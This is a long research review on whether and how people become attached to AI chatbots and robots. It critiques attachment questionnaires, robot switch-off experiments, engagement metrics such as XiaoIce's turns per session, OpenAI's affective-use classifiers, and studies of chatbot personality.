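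The Love Attitudes Scale toward AI shows that carefully adapting a theory of human love can change what its terms mean. In *Measuring Love Toward AI*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) criticize questionnaires that simply replaced "partner" with "AI", which led to items about exchanging gifts or visiting each other's homes. They started from Lee's theory, which distinguishes six styles of love: passionate (Eros), playful (Ludus), friendship-based (Storge), obsessive (Mania), selfless (Agape) and practical (Pragma). Their pilot studies indicated that two of these needed new definitions. Practical love, which in people involves things like a suitable family background, became an interest in the help an AI can give. Passionate love became attraction to the AI's looks and no longer included passion. Li and colleagues still conclude that people seek "passionate" relationships with AI, but the items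 support only the narrower claim that people want an AI lover to look attractive.

Li and colleagues cut 51 items to 24, four for each style, and tested them on three Chinese samples totalling 899 people. Alphas ranged from 0.76 to 0.90. Friendship-based love was the weakest factor. It shared more variance with another style than its own items shared with one another on average, although it passed a more lenient test of distinctness. They attribute this to nearly everyone scoring high on it (the average was 5.52 out of 7), which left little variation to analyse.

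A more basic problem is that participants could answer without ever having had an AI lover. Those who had never had one imagined one, as people without a partner do in the original questionnaire about human love. In the second sample, this group made up 199 of 311 people. They scored higher than the others on playful and obsessive love, and lower on selfless love, friendship-based love and attraction to looks. The scale therefore partly measures people's ideas about loving a machine, which are worth studying but are not attachment to an agent.

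| Scale | What the items are about | Who answered them | Attachment functions covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAABI | Whether the bond feels real, fear of losing the AI, confiding in it and comforting it, romance | 673 Chinese users, 474 of whom described a bond | Separation distress; safe haven and proximity in part; secure base not at all |
| EHARS | Wanting reassurance from the AI, keeping it at a distance | In Chen and colleagues' study, the same 474 users | None directly |
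| Love Attitudes Scale toward AI | Six styles of love | 899 Chinese adults, many of whom had never had an AI lover | None directly |

### When people say they are attached

Many studies ask a single question about attachment instead of using a scale. This is quick and doesn't impose a theory on participants, but it leaves them to decide what "attachment" means. In *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*, Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues (2025) asked about attachment in two ways, which gives a rare chance to see how people interpret the word.

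For five weeks in 2024, 89 people used ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or Pi for at least ten minutes a day to talk about personal matters such as stress, health or relationships. Another 60 used the internet and AI as usual. Every week, participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with the statement "I feel attached to [agent's name]". The ratings rose by 61% in the first group and by 28% in the second. The difference of 33 percentage points has a confidence interval from 2 to 64, so the true difference could be very small or very large. Percentages also exaggerate changes at the bottom of the scale, because a move from 1 to 2 is a 100% rise, while a move from 4 to 5 is a 25% rise.

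At the end, participants also rated the statement that they had developed an emotional attachment to AI. If both statements measured the same thing, most people whose weekly rating had risen should have agreed. But the correlation between the rise and the final answer was only 0.50, so the two shared about a quarter of their variation. Of the 45 active users whose attachment rating rose, 21 denied having developed an emotional attachment. They said that the text-only conversations felt unnatural, that the AI had limited emotional intelligence or that they had no shared experiences with it. Chandra and colleagues suggest that people can become attached in ways that aren't emotional, perhaps as someone gets attached to a routine. In attachment theory, this would not count as attachment.

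The correlation may make the two answers look more different than they are. One measures a change and the other an end state, so a user who was attached from the start could agree with the final statement without becoming more attached. Single ratings are also noisy, which weakens correlations. If each measure had a reliability of 0.7, a correlation of 0.50 would be about 0.71 without the noise. Even then, about half of the variation in one would be unrelated to the other.

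The rise in attachment correlated almost as strongly with a rise in how human the AI seemed (0.43) as with the final statement about emotional attachment. A measure of attachment should correlate much more strongly with another measure of attachment than with a measure of anthropomorphism. The instructions may also have influenced the answers, since they suggested, as one activity, trying to build a friendship or a deep emotional relationship with the AI. Participants who had read this and were asked every week whether they felt attached could guess what the researchers were looking for.

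Despite these problems, some participants may still have become attached. One felt that ChatGPT had been kind and supportive and knew things that even close friends did not, and wrote of the end of the study, "I cried saying goodbye to them on Monday night." This account describes comfort from a particular partner and distress at losing it, which is far more informative than a rating of 4 out of 5. More specific questions can capture more of such experiences. In the UK trial by Kirk and colleagues, for example, participants reported how sad they were at parting from the AI, which at least identifies one function of attachment.

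### Do the studies show attachment?

Some researchers think "attachment" should keep its strict meaning when the partner is a machine. *Human-AI attachment* describes one version of this view, in which a person is firmly attached to an AI if they seek it out when upset, are very distressed at separation, and consistently feel safe or comforted with it. Few studies meet even this standard. In *Exploring Emotional Connections*, Mitchell and Jeon reviewed research on attachment to robots and found that it was seldom firmly based on attachment theory.

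*Designing Ethical Social Robots*, a field study with older adults, mixes attachment with other impressions of the robot. It gave 14 people an attachment questionnaire, but also treated high ratings for human-likeness and likeability as possible signs of attachment. Participants with higher attachment scores tended to find the robot easier to use and to see it more as a social being (both correlations were 0.42). With so few people, these correlations are very uncertain. If they are real, attachment may grow when a robot is easy to use, or the questionnaire may partly measure satisfaction with the robot.

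A review led by Onour Impram and Attila Szabo in the journal *Addictive Behaviors Reports* applied the strict standard to studies of both robots and chatbots. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the team examined what 12 original studies, published or posted between 2010 and 2025, had measured. To count as attachment, a bond had to be stable and serve all four functions. The team also separated attachment from anthropomorphism, social presence, companionship and parasocial relationships. They concluded that people form bonds with these systems that matter to them, but that the studies do not show true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

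One of the 12 studies, a survey of students who used the companion app Replika, found that nine in ten felt moderate or high social support from the chatbot. Support is related to the safe haven function, but a person can get it from a helpline or a stranger on a train. The survey does not show whether the students would accept a different chatbot in Replika's place, or whether Replika gave them the confidence to do other things.

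The review is weaker as a summary of the whole field because the team did not try to find every relevant study. The records of the original database search had not survived, so the team rechecked each source, dropped two and added one it had missed. Two of the 12 studies were preprints. The conclusion also does not rule out attachment to an agent. If researchers measure only comfort, the other three functions remain untested, and a user may well have all of them. Chen and colleagues' interviews fit this possibility. Of their 52 participants, 33 described distress at the AI being unavailable or losing its memory, although the researchers had selected participants for their emotional involvement.

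The opposing camp thinks that attachment theory already explains such bonds well. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions* presents it as a clear framework for understanding how chatbots create deep emotional bonds, and De Freitas finds all four functions in users of companion apps. The two sides disagree partly about what counts as evidence. Finding each function in some users shows that a chatbot can serve it. To show that a person is attached, researchers need to find the functions together in that person, directed at one agent and lasting over time. None of the scales from 2025 and 2026 has yet provided this evidence, because a single survey cannot show that a bond lasts.

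### Do the missing functions matter?

The strict definition may be the wrong test, since a man who weeps when a company shuts down his chatbot has lost something even if it was never a secure base for him. *What is Digital Attachment?* proposes to treat bonds with responsive digital partners as their own category, separate from parasocial ties and addiction. Its definition requires a sustained bond in which the user is emotionally invested, and a partner that responds or seems to. Chen and colleagues similarly want to describe such bonds in their own right before judging whether they are healthy.

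Research on close relationships gives this reply some support. Smith, Bradbury and Karney (2025), in *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, find that conversations with chatbots have some of the features psychologists use to identify close relationships. The person and the chatbot influence each other, they talk often and about many things, and the person can perceive the chatbot's replies as supportive. A relationship with these features can affect someone's life without being an attachment.

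The reply is right that researchers should not ignore a bond because it lacks a function, but the functions still help predict how a bond will affect the user. Because HAABI omits the secure base, two users who confide in their chatbots every night and dread losing them could score the same, even if one gains the confidence to ring the clinic, as Colin did, and the other keeps talking to the chatbot instead.

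## What can behaviour and chat records show about attachment?

A questionnaire about attachment is accurate only if people know what they feel and are willing to say so. Colin might tell a researcher that Skipper is just a program because the truth embarrasses him. He might overstate the bond because it makes a better story, or say he feels attached because the researcher obviously hopes he does.

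People may not describe their own AI use accurately. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, blocked 625 active ChatGPT users from AI assistants, some for one day and the rest for two weeks. Two weeks after the block ended, people in the two-week group reported clearly less AI use than people in the one-day group. But among the 326 who shared their ChatGPT records, the groups did not reliably differ in messages, sessions or minutes. Part of the mismatch could reflect a real drop in the use of other AI tools, because the survey asked about AI in general. Some participants may also have reported less use because they thought the researchers expected it.

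Researchers therefore also study what people do, such as how long they hesitate before switching off a robot, how often they open an app or what they type. But the same behaviour can have different causes. If Colin opens Skipper at nine every evening, he may miss it, be in the habit of opening it, or just want the crossword. To claim attachment, a researcher has to rule out the other explanations, usually by adding a comparison.

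### Reluctance to harm a robot

The best-known experiments of this kind used robots and predate today's chatbots. In *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!* (Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues, 2007), people played the code-breaking game Mastermind for eight minutes in a team with the iCat, a 38-centimetre robot with a movable face. The robot suggested either good or bad moves, and it either asked politely to make a suggestion or insisted that it was its turn. The researchers warned participants that switching the robot off would erase its memory and personality forever. When the experimenter told them to switch it off, the robot begged them not to, and its speech slowed as they turned the dial.

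Everyone switched it off. These are the average times, in seconds, from the instruction until the dial reached "off".

| | Polite robot | Insistent robot |
|---|---|---|
| Good suggestions | 34.5 | 15.3 |
| Bad suggestions | 17.7 | 11.8 |

Both politeness and good suggestions reliably increased hesitation. However, Bartneck and colleagues excluded 11 of the 49 participants, mostly because a software fault gave the first seven the same puzzle several times. That left eight or eleven people per version, and the times for the polite, clever robot varied so much that one or two very slow people could have raised its average considerably. The researchers advise "great care" with the results.

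They interpreted hesitation as a sign that the robot seemed alive. But people might have waited out of politeness for the robot to finish pleading, turned the dial slowly to hear its voice change, or felt uneasy about wiping a clever machine that looked expensive. Since the robot begged in every version, the experiment cannot show how much of the delay was a response to the begging.

Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants*, varied whether a robot objected to being switched off. Their 85 participants, nearly all students, spent about ten minutes planning a week and answering questions with Nao, a small humanoid robot. If a participant preferred pizza to pasta, the social version joked that it had once eaten a pizza as big as itself, while the functional version noted the answer and moved on. A voice over a loudspeaker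 then told participants they could switch the robot off if they liked. For about half of the participants, the robot cried "Please do not switch me off!" and said it was scared.

After the plea, 13 of 43 people left the robot on, compared with only 1 of 42 without it. The robot's conversational style did not reliably affect this choice, but it did affect how long people took to make it.

| Average hesitation in seconds | Robot objected | Robot stayed silent |
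|---|---|---|
| Social style | 6.2 | 5.1 |
| Functional style | 14.4 | 4.3 |

The researchers had expected people to hesitate longest before switching off the social robot. Instead, people hesitated longest over the functional robot, even though they liked it less, which is a problem for using hesitation to measure a bond. The researchers suggest that an emotional outburst from such a businesslike machine confused people. The hesitation times also leave out the 14 people who never tried to switch the robot off, who were probably among the most reluctant.

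Some of those 14 said they felt sorry for the robot or did not want to act against its will. Others were curious whether it would keep talking, were afraid of doing something wrong, or pointed out that they had a choice. Even feeling sorry for the robot does not require attachment, since people also feel sorry for strangers.

Darling, Nandy and Breazeal (2015), in *Empathic concern and the effect of stories in human-robot interaction*, tried to separate compassion from concern about a valuable object. They showed 101 people a Hexbug Nano, a small insect-like toy, and then told them to hit it with a mallet. Some had first read that the toy was called Frank, that he was friendly but easily distracted, and that his favourite colour was red. Others had read about an unnamed "object" that had got out of the building and behaved oddly ever since. People hesitated an average of 3.5 seconds with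 no story, 5.4 seconds with Frank and 6.1 seconds with the unnamed object. Giving the toy a name and a character did not clearly make people hesitate longer than giving it only a history. Movement made no reliable difference overall, but the stories had a clear effect only when the toy stayed still.

People who scored high on a test of concern for others waited 6.4 seconds, compared with 3.6 for low scorers. Among people who saw a motionless toy, those with more concern for others tended to hesitate longer if they had read a story (a correlation of 0.37), but not otherwise (−0.12). This suggests that compassion was at least part of the reason they hesitated, since compassionate people would have no special reason to hesitate if the story merely made the toy seem more valuable. It was not attachment, though, because they had met the toy only minutes earlier and had never talked to it.

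To test for attachment, researchers could have people use one robot for several weeks, then ask half of them to switch off that robot and the other half to switch off an identical one they had never used. Both robots would make the same plea not to be switched off. Politeness, curiosity and fear of breaking something would affect both groups, so any extra reluctance in the first group would be specific to the familiar robot. The test relies on Ainsworth's definition of attachment, in which nobody else can replace the partner. None of the three experiments included this comparison or lasted long enough for a bond to form, although the UK trial by Kirk and colleagues did let people choose whether to say goodbye to an AI after a month of use.

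### Time, visits and turns

Companies can measure use more easily than reluctance, because their servers record every message. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (2026), a study of the mental health chatbot Ash, is a typical example. It counted each user's active days, sessions, messages and minutes over the first four weeks. It capped each session at 120 minutes so that leaving the app open all day would not count as heavy use.

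Microsoft made a measure of this kind the goal of an entire product. XiaoIce, a chatbot that the company launched in China in 2014, had the persona of an affectionate 18-year-old girl with a good sense of humour. According to Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018), in *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot*, Microsoft wanted users to form long-term emotional connections with it. The developers measured success by conversation-turns per session (CPS), where a turn is a message from the user and the chatbot's reply:

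CPS = total number of turns / number of sessions

The developers treated a conversation as a series of decisions. At each turn, the system identifies the state of the conversation, chooses a skill such as small talk, music or ticket booking, and then a reply within that skill. The user's response provides a reward, and they looked for the choices that would maximise long-run CPS.

XiaoIce's average number of turns per session rose from 5 in 2014 to 23 in 2016 and was still 23 in 2018, when the chatbot had attracted 660 million users. The developers' study of conversations between people found an average of 9. But people do not necessarily have longer conversations with those they are closest to. A wife might text her husband "Home by six?", get "Yes", and end the session after one turn. The rise also did not come from a controlled experiment. Microsoft kept adding features and expanding to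 new countries, so both the chatbot and its users changed.

CPS also doesn't measure how often people come back. Someone who chats with XiaoIce for 40 turns and never returns has a CPS of 40. If Colin talks to Skipper for 8 turns on each of 30 evenings, his CPS is 8.

Microsoft's developers knew that CPS could mislead. A chatbot can lengthen a conversation by repeatedly asking what the user means, and a useful skill can shorten one by completing the user's task. They averaged CPS over one to six months and also tracked the number of active users, since few people return to a dull chatbot. Their logs included a text conversation that lasted more than 29 hours, and they limited sessions to 30 minutes to make users take breaks.

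These precautions make CPS a better measure of engagement, but a user can be engaged without being attached. The comparisons below would help distinguish engagement from attachment.

| Measure | What else could raise it | A useful comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Session length | A long task, or an app left open | Time spent on personal talk and on tasks, without idle periods |
| Return rate | Habit, or a job that comes up every day | Visits after a bad day and after an ordinary one |
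| Turns per session | Curiosity, misunderstandings, needless questions | Turns with the usual agent and with an equally capable stranger |

Researchers can also test attachment by taking the agent away. Participants in Zhao and colleagues' experiment had used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, and 84% used it mostly for productivity. Two weeks without AI did not reliably change their mood compared with the control group, and they became slightly less lonely. This suggests people can use an agent every day without being distressed when they lose it. But the researchers accepted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, so anyone who dreaded losing it probably did not sign up. To study attachment, researchers would need to recruit users of companion apps and check whether a substitute chatbot relieved their distress.

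Time spent using AI may be a poor measure even of dependence. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), young adults' own accounts of their dependence on AI did not match some existing measures, particularly those based on time.

### Classifying what people type

Researchers can learn more from a conversation's content than from its length, but they cannot read millions of conversations themselves. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), Phang, Lampe and colleagues, from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, used a language model to look for affective cues, which are signs that emotion plays a meaningful part in an exchange. They wrote 25 automated classifiers. Each one prompts the model with a question about a piece of text, such as whether the chatbot has called the user by a pet name like "honey", and the model answers yes, no or unsure.

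Five broad classifiers check a whole conversation for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem issues and possible dependence. The other twenty check for specific cues, but each runs only if a related broad classifier has flagged the conversation. This saves computing power, but an error at the first stage can cause a cue to be missed. Suppose a user types "Can't wait to tell you how the darts goes on Thursday". One of the specific classifiers checks for this kind of eagerness, but it doesn't run if the broad classifiers flag nothing in the conversation.

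OpenAI applied the classifiers to over 3 million conversations, producing about 36 million classifications. Its public summary, *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), mentions "nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions", which readers could easily mistake for the number of conversations. The study concentrated on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud. It defined heavy users as anyone among the top 1,000 senders of voice messages on any day of the study, and compared them with a random sample of voice users.

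To protect privacy, no person read the conversations. The system kept only the labels, linked to internal user identifiers so that the researchers could follow changes over time. So nobody could check a surprising result to see whether "I love you" was meant for ChatGPT or came from a song. The researchers had tested the classifiers on only a small set of examples.

The researchers then examined about 6,000 heavy users who mostly spoke English. For most of them, most classifiers were triggered in fewer than 1% of conversations. A given cue appeared regularly only among the top tenth of users for that cue, and for a few people it appeared in more than half of their conversations. An average across all users would hide the people most likely to have a bond. Even among heavy users, most conversations were not emotional. Among those active on at least 14 days, cues mostly stayed level or became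 less common, though they increased for a small group. A level trend could reflect either a stable bond or no bond.

The labels partly match what people say about themselves. Among about 400 users who also answered a survey, those who considered ChatGPT a friend were more likely to express affection and seek support in their chats. The survey was voluntary, so these users may not be typical.

The classifiers can also flag messages that don't reflect a bond with the chatbot. One counts "Thank you for being here" as affectionate or appreciative language, but some people would say that to anyone who helped them, out of politeness. Researchers could check for this by looking at how the same person writes to a customer service bot. Another classifier, for distress when the chatbot is unavailable, includes frustration at its "failing to serve the user's purpose". That would include a student who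 is frustrated because her essay is due in an hour, even if another chatbot would help her just as well.

Chat records can also mislead researchers because users choose which product they use. In everyday use, most cues appeared 3 to 10 times as often in voice conversations as in text. But a randomised trial published with the analysis found no clear sign that voice made users more emotional, so people who want emotional conversations probably choose voice. Some classifiers also count cues in the chatbot's own messages, so a warmer personality can raise the counts without any change in the user.

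In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of all its users, or about 1.2 million people, showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in a given week, according to Gizmodo. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* quotes the company's wording as "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment", so the estimate does not establish that these people were attached.

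Signs of reliance are far more common on companion apps. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 114 transcripts donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika. They looked for emotional overreliance, meaning reliance that becomes compulsive, exclusive or damaging to a person's independence. They regard attachment as separate and not necessarily a problem. Unlike OpenAI, they had five human annotators read and label the conversations. They had already removed 41 transcripts that consisted only of role-play, since what a user writes for a character may not reflect the user's own feelings.

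The annotators found at least one sign of overreliance in 63.2% of the conversations but in only 9.8% of the users' turns. The figures differ because a single sign marks a whole conversation. If every turn had an independent 9.8% chance of containing a sign, a conversation with 10 user turns would have a 64% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.902¹⁰), and one with 50 turns would have a 99% chance. Real signs tend to cluster, so the increase would be less steep, but the share of conversations with a sign still depends partly on how long people talk.

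The researchers then tested whether language models could reproduce the annotators' labels. Openly available models detected 12 of the 14 behaviours satisfactorily in at least one set-up, so automated counts are feasible if people check them first. But even accurate labels cannot show a lasting bond if the record is too short, and half of the 63 donors whose files had usable dates had chat histories spanning about two and a half hours or less.

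Researchers can also count words without interpreting the messages. In *Do Attachment Styles Shape ChatGPT Usage?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 168 ChatGPT users aged 18 to 25 a questionnaire about romantic relationships and analysed 19,930 short messages from those with usable chat histories. People with more attachment anxiety worry about abandonment and want reassurance. They used more emotional words, referred to themselves more and wrote more about the future. The questionnaire measured how they relate to partners in general, and they may write this way to everyone. Comparing their chats with their messages to friends would show whether any of these patterns are specific to ChatGPT.

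## Does a personality make talking to a machine feel more natural?

Most experiments on agents' personalities measure how a conversation felt, usually soon after it ended, and do not try to detect attachment. They also do not share a measure of naturalness. Some researchers ask how human the agent seemed or how strong the sense of social presence was. Others ask how satisfied people were, how much they enjoyed the conversation, or whether they would talk to the agent again. The answers can differ. For example, a railway chatbot that rebooks a ticket in two short messages may leave a traveller fully satisfied but with no sense of social presence.

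### What people say they want

In March 2024, a UK government body and the polling company Deltapoll surveyed 1,583 adults about human-like chatbots. The AI Security Institute's *Should AI systems behave like people?* (2024) includes these results, which leave out undecided answers.

| Statement | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots should behave as realistically as possible | 31% | 46% |
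| A chatbot may say it is "happy to help" | 52% | 26% |
| A chatbot may express joy or loneliness | 19% | 61% |
| An informal chatbot is better than a stiff, formal one | 22% | 48% |
| Relationships with AI are acceptable if they ease loneliness | 17% | 65% |

Half the respondents saw each statement in a reversed form, to offset people's tendency to agree. Most respondents accepted polite phrases that imply a feeling but did not want a machine to claim to have one. Many also preferred a businesslike manner to a chatty one.

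About a third of the respondents had never used a chatbot, and hardly anyone had spoken to one aloud. Two months later, OpenAI demonstrated a voice for GPT-4o that laughed, teased and told a user "you're making me blush". The AI Security Institute published its results that September. By late 2025, the institute was reporting that one in 25 UK adults turned to AI for support or conversation every day, according to TechWorld BD's *One in three use AI for emotional support* (2025). Attitudes may have softened in between, or people may use chatbots in ways they disapprove of in general. Either way, a poll about chatbots in general is a poor guide to how someone will feel while using one.

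### Lively agents and reserved ones

Ahmad, Siemon and Robra-Bissantz (2021), in *Communicating with Machines*, showed 263 people two three-minute videos of a chatbot called Raffi chatting with someone. The extraverted Raffi paid compliments, wrote short, breezy sentences and kept changing the subject. The introverted Raffi talked mainly about books and travel and wrote long, careful sentences. Participants watched the videos in random order and imagined being the person in the chat.

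On scales from 1 to 7, viewers gave the extraverted version of Raffi 5.50 for social presence and the introverted one 5.30. For satisfaction with the conversation, the scores were 5.25 and 5.08. Both differences are small, about 0.18 standard deviations. Chance alone would produce differences this large 4.8% and 4.6% of the time, just under the usual 5% threshold, and neither result would pass after the standard correction for testing several outcomes at once. Ratings of how human Raffi seemed, on a scale from 1 to 9, were 7.22 and 7.08, which is not a reliable difference.

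Ahmad and colleagues conclude that giving a chatbot a personality makes it seem more human, because the extraverted and introverted versions of the chatbot, Raffi, both scored well above the middle of the scale. But the experiment had no version without a personality, and a Raffi with plain replies might have scored 7 as well. In the videos, the extraverted Raffi talked to an extravert and the introverted Raffi to an introvert, so viewers may have been responding partly to the livelier human.

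In a second experiment, described in *Influence of Personality and Communication Behavior of a Conversational Agent* (Koleva, Vergari and colleagues, 2024), 30 students talked directly to a virtual assistant that suggested things to do in their city. The assistant appeared in augmented reality, which adds virtual objects to a view of the real surroundings. One version, Sammy, was a cheerful blue mouse who made jokes, and the other, Olive, was a serious green figure with a more human shape. Each student met each character twice, once with friendly gestures and once with bored, irritated ones.

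Of the 30 students, 24 preferred Sammy to Olive. The two characters' scores for co-presence, the part of social presence that concerns being together with someone, were much closer, at 4.21 for Sammy and 4.04 for Olive. The difference is roughly a quarter of the spread of the scores. Both results can be true because even a slight preference for Sammy counts toward the 24. Students also rated Sammy more useful (5.48 against 5.09), although both characters gave the same information.

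It is unclear what made Sammy more popular. He differed from Olive in his jokes, voice, body and species, and Koleva and colleagues suggest that his unrealistic appearance may have increased the sense of co-presence. The effect of gestures is easier to isolate, because each character appeared with both friendly and irritated ones. Attractiveness was rated 5.83 with friendly gestures and 4.94 with irritated ones, a bigger difference than the one between the characters. No version had neutral gestures, so it is unclear whether the friendly ones pleased people or the irritated ones put them off. Irritation seems to have mattered a good deal. When the students named the version they enjoyed least, 70% chose the irritated Olive, and several complained that she was rude.

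In *User Perceptions of Extraversion in Chatbots after Repeated Use* (Völkel, Schoedel and colleagues, 2022), 34 people used each of three stress-tracking chatbots for four days. After using each one, they rated from 1 to 5 how much they would like to talk to it again.

| Chatbot | Wish to talk to it again | People who ranked it first | Words written per stressful event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraverted | 3.71 | 21 | About 45 |
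| Average | 3.15 | 7 | About 36 |
| Introverted | 3.47 | 6 | About 52 |

The extraverted chatbot did reliably better than the average one on the first measure, and it ranked above both others in the final ranking. People found all three about equally easy to use, so ease of use does not explain the difference. One person who ranked the extraverted chatbot first said it was "closer to speaking to a real person", and another compared it to a friendship with someone who checks in on you. Those who ranked it lower called it "overfamiliar", "unprofessional" or "trying to be cool".

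However, participants wrote reliably more to the introverted chatbot than to the average one, even though they reported equally many stressful events to each. Völkel and colleagues suggest that people write more to a chatbot that seems human, and participants had often described the average one as robotic. The introverted chatbot's formal questions, such as "What transpired?", may also have seemed to require a full account. The analysis compared each chatbot only with the average one, so it does not show that people wrote more to the introverted chatbot than to the extraverted one. It does show that the agent people like best need not be the one they write to most, so measuring only one of these could easily lead a researcher to misjudge the other.

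### What a control group changes

In the film-adviser experiment by Dregger and colleagues, people felt a stronger sense of social presence with the chatbot that used friendly humour than with the one that used aggressive humour (3.17 against 2.50), and were more satisfied with it (3.51 against 2.77). Both differences are fairly large, at 0.7 to 0.8 standard deviations. Without the rest of the experiment, these results would look like good evidence that friendly humour improves a chatbot.

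But the experiment also included GPT-4o with no personality instruction, which scored 3.68 for satisfaction, and a deliberately serious version, which scored 3.69. The friendly jokes therefore produced no measurable improvement over the plain model. Based on the published averages and spreads, the friendly version scored 0.17 lower than the plain model, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of about −0.62 to 0.28, so a modest gain or a moderate loss is possible. The aggressive version scored 0.91 lower than the plain model, with an interval of about −1.31 to −0.51, so aggressive jokes clearly reduced satisfaction.

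The harm may have been greater than measured, because the researchers kept only people who had exchanged at least five messages with the adviser and spent at least 12 minutes on the task. This excluded anyone who gave up on a rude adviser early.

The only reliable difference in social presence was between the friendly and aggressive versions. Dregger and colleagues do not report the plain model's average, so the difference could have arisen because aggressive jokes reduced social presence, even if friendly ones added nothing. Satisfaction was slightly higher in the control group than with the friendly version, and enjoyment did not differ reliably between any of the versions. Dregger and colleagues nevertheless conclude that friendly humour tends to increase both social presence and satisfaction.

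The paper's other two experiments also had a control group. The table sets the plain model beside the extreme versions in each.

| Chatbot's job | Outcome | Least appealing manner | Plain model | Most appealing manner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returning a parcel (88 people) | Wish to use it in future, 1 to 5 | 1.82 (poor service) | 3.51 | 3.41 (excellent service) |
| Returning a parcel | Willingness to recommend it, 1 to 10 | 2.14 (poor service) | 8.21 | 9.31 (excellent service) |
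| Checking emails for fraud (135 people) | Quality of the experience, −5 to 5 | 0.43 (most machine-like) | 0.55 | 0.80 (most human-like) |

In the parcel experiment, which used videos, only the poor version differed reliably from the rest, and it did so on every outcome. The excellent-service version scored 1.1 points higher than the plain model on willingness to recommend, but with 26 and 19 people in those groups the difference was not reliable. This is the paper's best hint that a carefully designed manner can improve on the default, and the comparison would be worth repeating with several hundred people.

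The email experiment comes closest to testing naturalness because the researchers varied how much the chatbot sounded like a machine. People noticed the robotic version, but they did not rate their experience with it reliably lower, and they followed its advice with about as much trust. A chatbot that works through a fixed checklist to catch a fraudster may not need to sound human. The experiment could also have missed a real effect, since only 24 people used the most robotic version and the researchers had to discard their main trust measure as unreliable.

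### A default with manners

The plain model is hard to beat partly because companies put a lot of work into its default manner. In the parcel experiment, people found GPT-4o's own replies about as helpful and professional as replies written to show excellent service. According to Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From Fixed to Flexible*, OpenAI intended GPT-5 to feel like "chatting with a helpful friend with PhD-level intelligence", and it released the model with a set of personalities for users to choose from. A default manner can also go wrong. Dregger and colleagues note that OpenAI had to withdraw an update in 2025 after users complained that it was relentlessly positive.

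A control group that uses an uninstructed model shows whether a new personality improves on the one the model already has. It cannot show what a conversation with no personality would be like, and perhaps nothing could. When Völkel and colleagues wrote their average chatbot, they left out emotion and self-disclosure and kept it polite. Some users still called it "cold" and "clinical", words that describe a personality.

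The extraverted stress-tracker may have done better against its baseline than the friendly film adviser did against GPT-4o because warmth improved a flat script more than it improved a language model that already sounded agreeable. The difference may also come from how the experiments were designed. Each stress-tracking participant used all three chatbots, and being able to compare them tends to exaggerate differences, whereas each participant in the film study used only one adviser. An experiment that assigned different people to a flat script, a lively script and an uninstructed language model would help separate these explanations.

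A designer could fairly object that the added personalities were crude. GPT-4o put a joke into nearly every reply, which few people would enjoy in a friend. Dregger and colleagues distinguish a sense of humour from humour competence, which is knowing when a joke will be welcome, and their prompts supplied only a sense of humour. The tasks were also practical, and someone who wants a film for tonight may care less about the adviser's character than Colin does about Skipper's on a lonely evening. The evidence therefore supports a conclusion only about short, practical tasks, where an unpleasant or unhelpful manner does clear harm and a pleasant personality adds little or nothing to a competent default.

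### Letting users adjust the personality

Perhaps a personality helps only when it suits the person and the moment. Jayasiriwardene and colleagues gave 60 people a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 with eight sliders for traits such as decency, vibrancy and subservience. Each person had three conversations, in random order, about the stress of a looming deadline, a nightmare in which a giant talking sandwich chased them, and leading a difficult team. They set all the sliders before each conversation and could then change one slider after each reply.

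People rated their trust in automated systems at 3.57 on average before the experiment, and their trust in this chatbot at 3.85 afterwards. The gain of 0.28 (confidence interval 0.15 to 0.40) is unlikely to be due to chance, but it compares trust in automation generally with trust in one chatbot that people had just used. Nobody used the same chatbot with its sliders fixed, so people might have trusted GPT-4.1 just as much without them. Fifteen of the 60 participants also said that moving the sliders made little difference, which makes it harder to attribute the gain to the sliders.

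The settings people chose are more informative. Across all three tasks, people consistently wanted the chatbot to be helpful and seldom changed its decency or engagement. These are roughly the qualities people saw in GPT-4o without instructions, which is another reason to expect only small gains over a good default. People differed in how much more they wanted. In the conversation about stress, 47% ended with a warm, lively, collaborative partner and 38% with a calm assistant, high in helpfulness and low in most other traits. If a designer gave everyone the lively version, some users' gains could cancel out others' annoyance, leaving no average effect.

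Five people compared the chatbot to a close friend, and others called the conversations fun or said they could count on it. One called it a good buddy but added, "I'm still always aware that I'm talking to a machine", so people can evidently feel at ease with an agent without forgetting what it is.

### Does feeling natural lead to attachment?

An agent that feels natural to talk to could make attachment more likely. People avoid awkward conversations, so they may spend more time with a smoother agent and confide in it more, and a bond needs both. In the five-week study by Chandra and colleagues, some people said one reason they were not emotionally attached was that text-only conversation felt unnatural. Attachment ratings also tended to rise along with ratings of how human the AI seemed.

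A correlation between finding an agent natural and being attached to it doesn't show that the naturalness came first. Someone who grows fond of an agent may begin to see it as more human, and a lonely or imaginative person may be quicker to do both. Researchers can randomly assign an agent's manner but not how natural a user finds it. Even if a warm agent made people feel more at ease in the first week and more attached in the sixth, the warmth might have caused each effect separately.

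Either of the two outcomes can also occur without the other. A hotel receptionist can be delightful to talk to, but few guests miss the receptionist after they check out. Skipper might be stilted and repeat himself, and Colin could still turn to him after bad news because he has always been there. Attachment depends on seeking comfort from one particular partner and feeling steadier for it, which questions about satisfaction, enjoyment or social presence don't measure. The closest measure in these experiments is whether people wanted to talk to a chatbot again, but they could equally want to because they found its stress reports useful.

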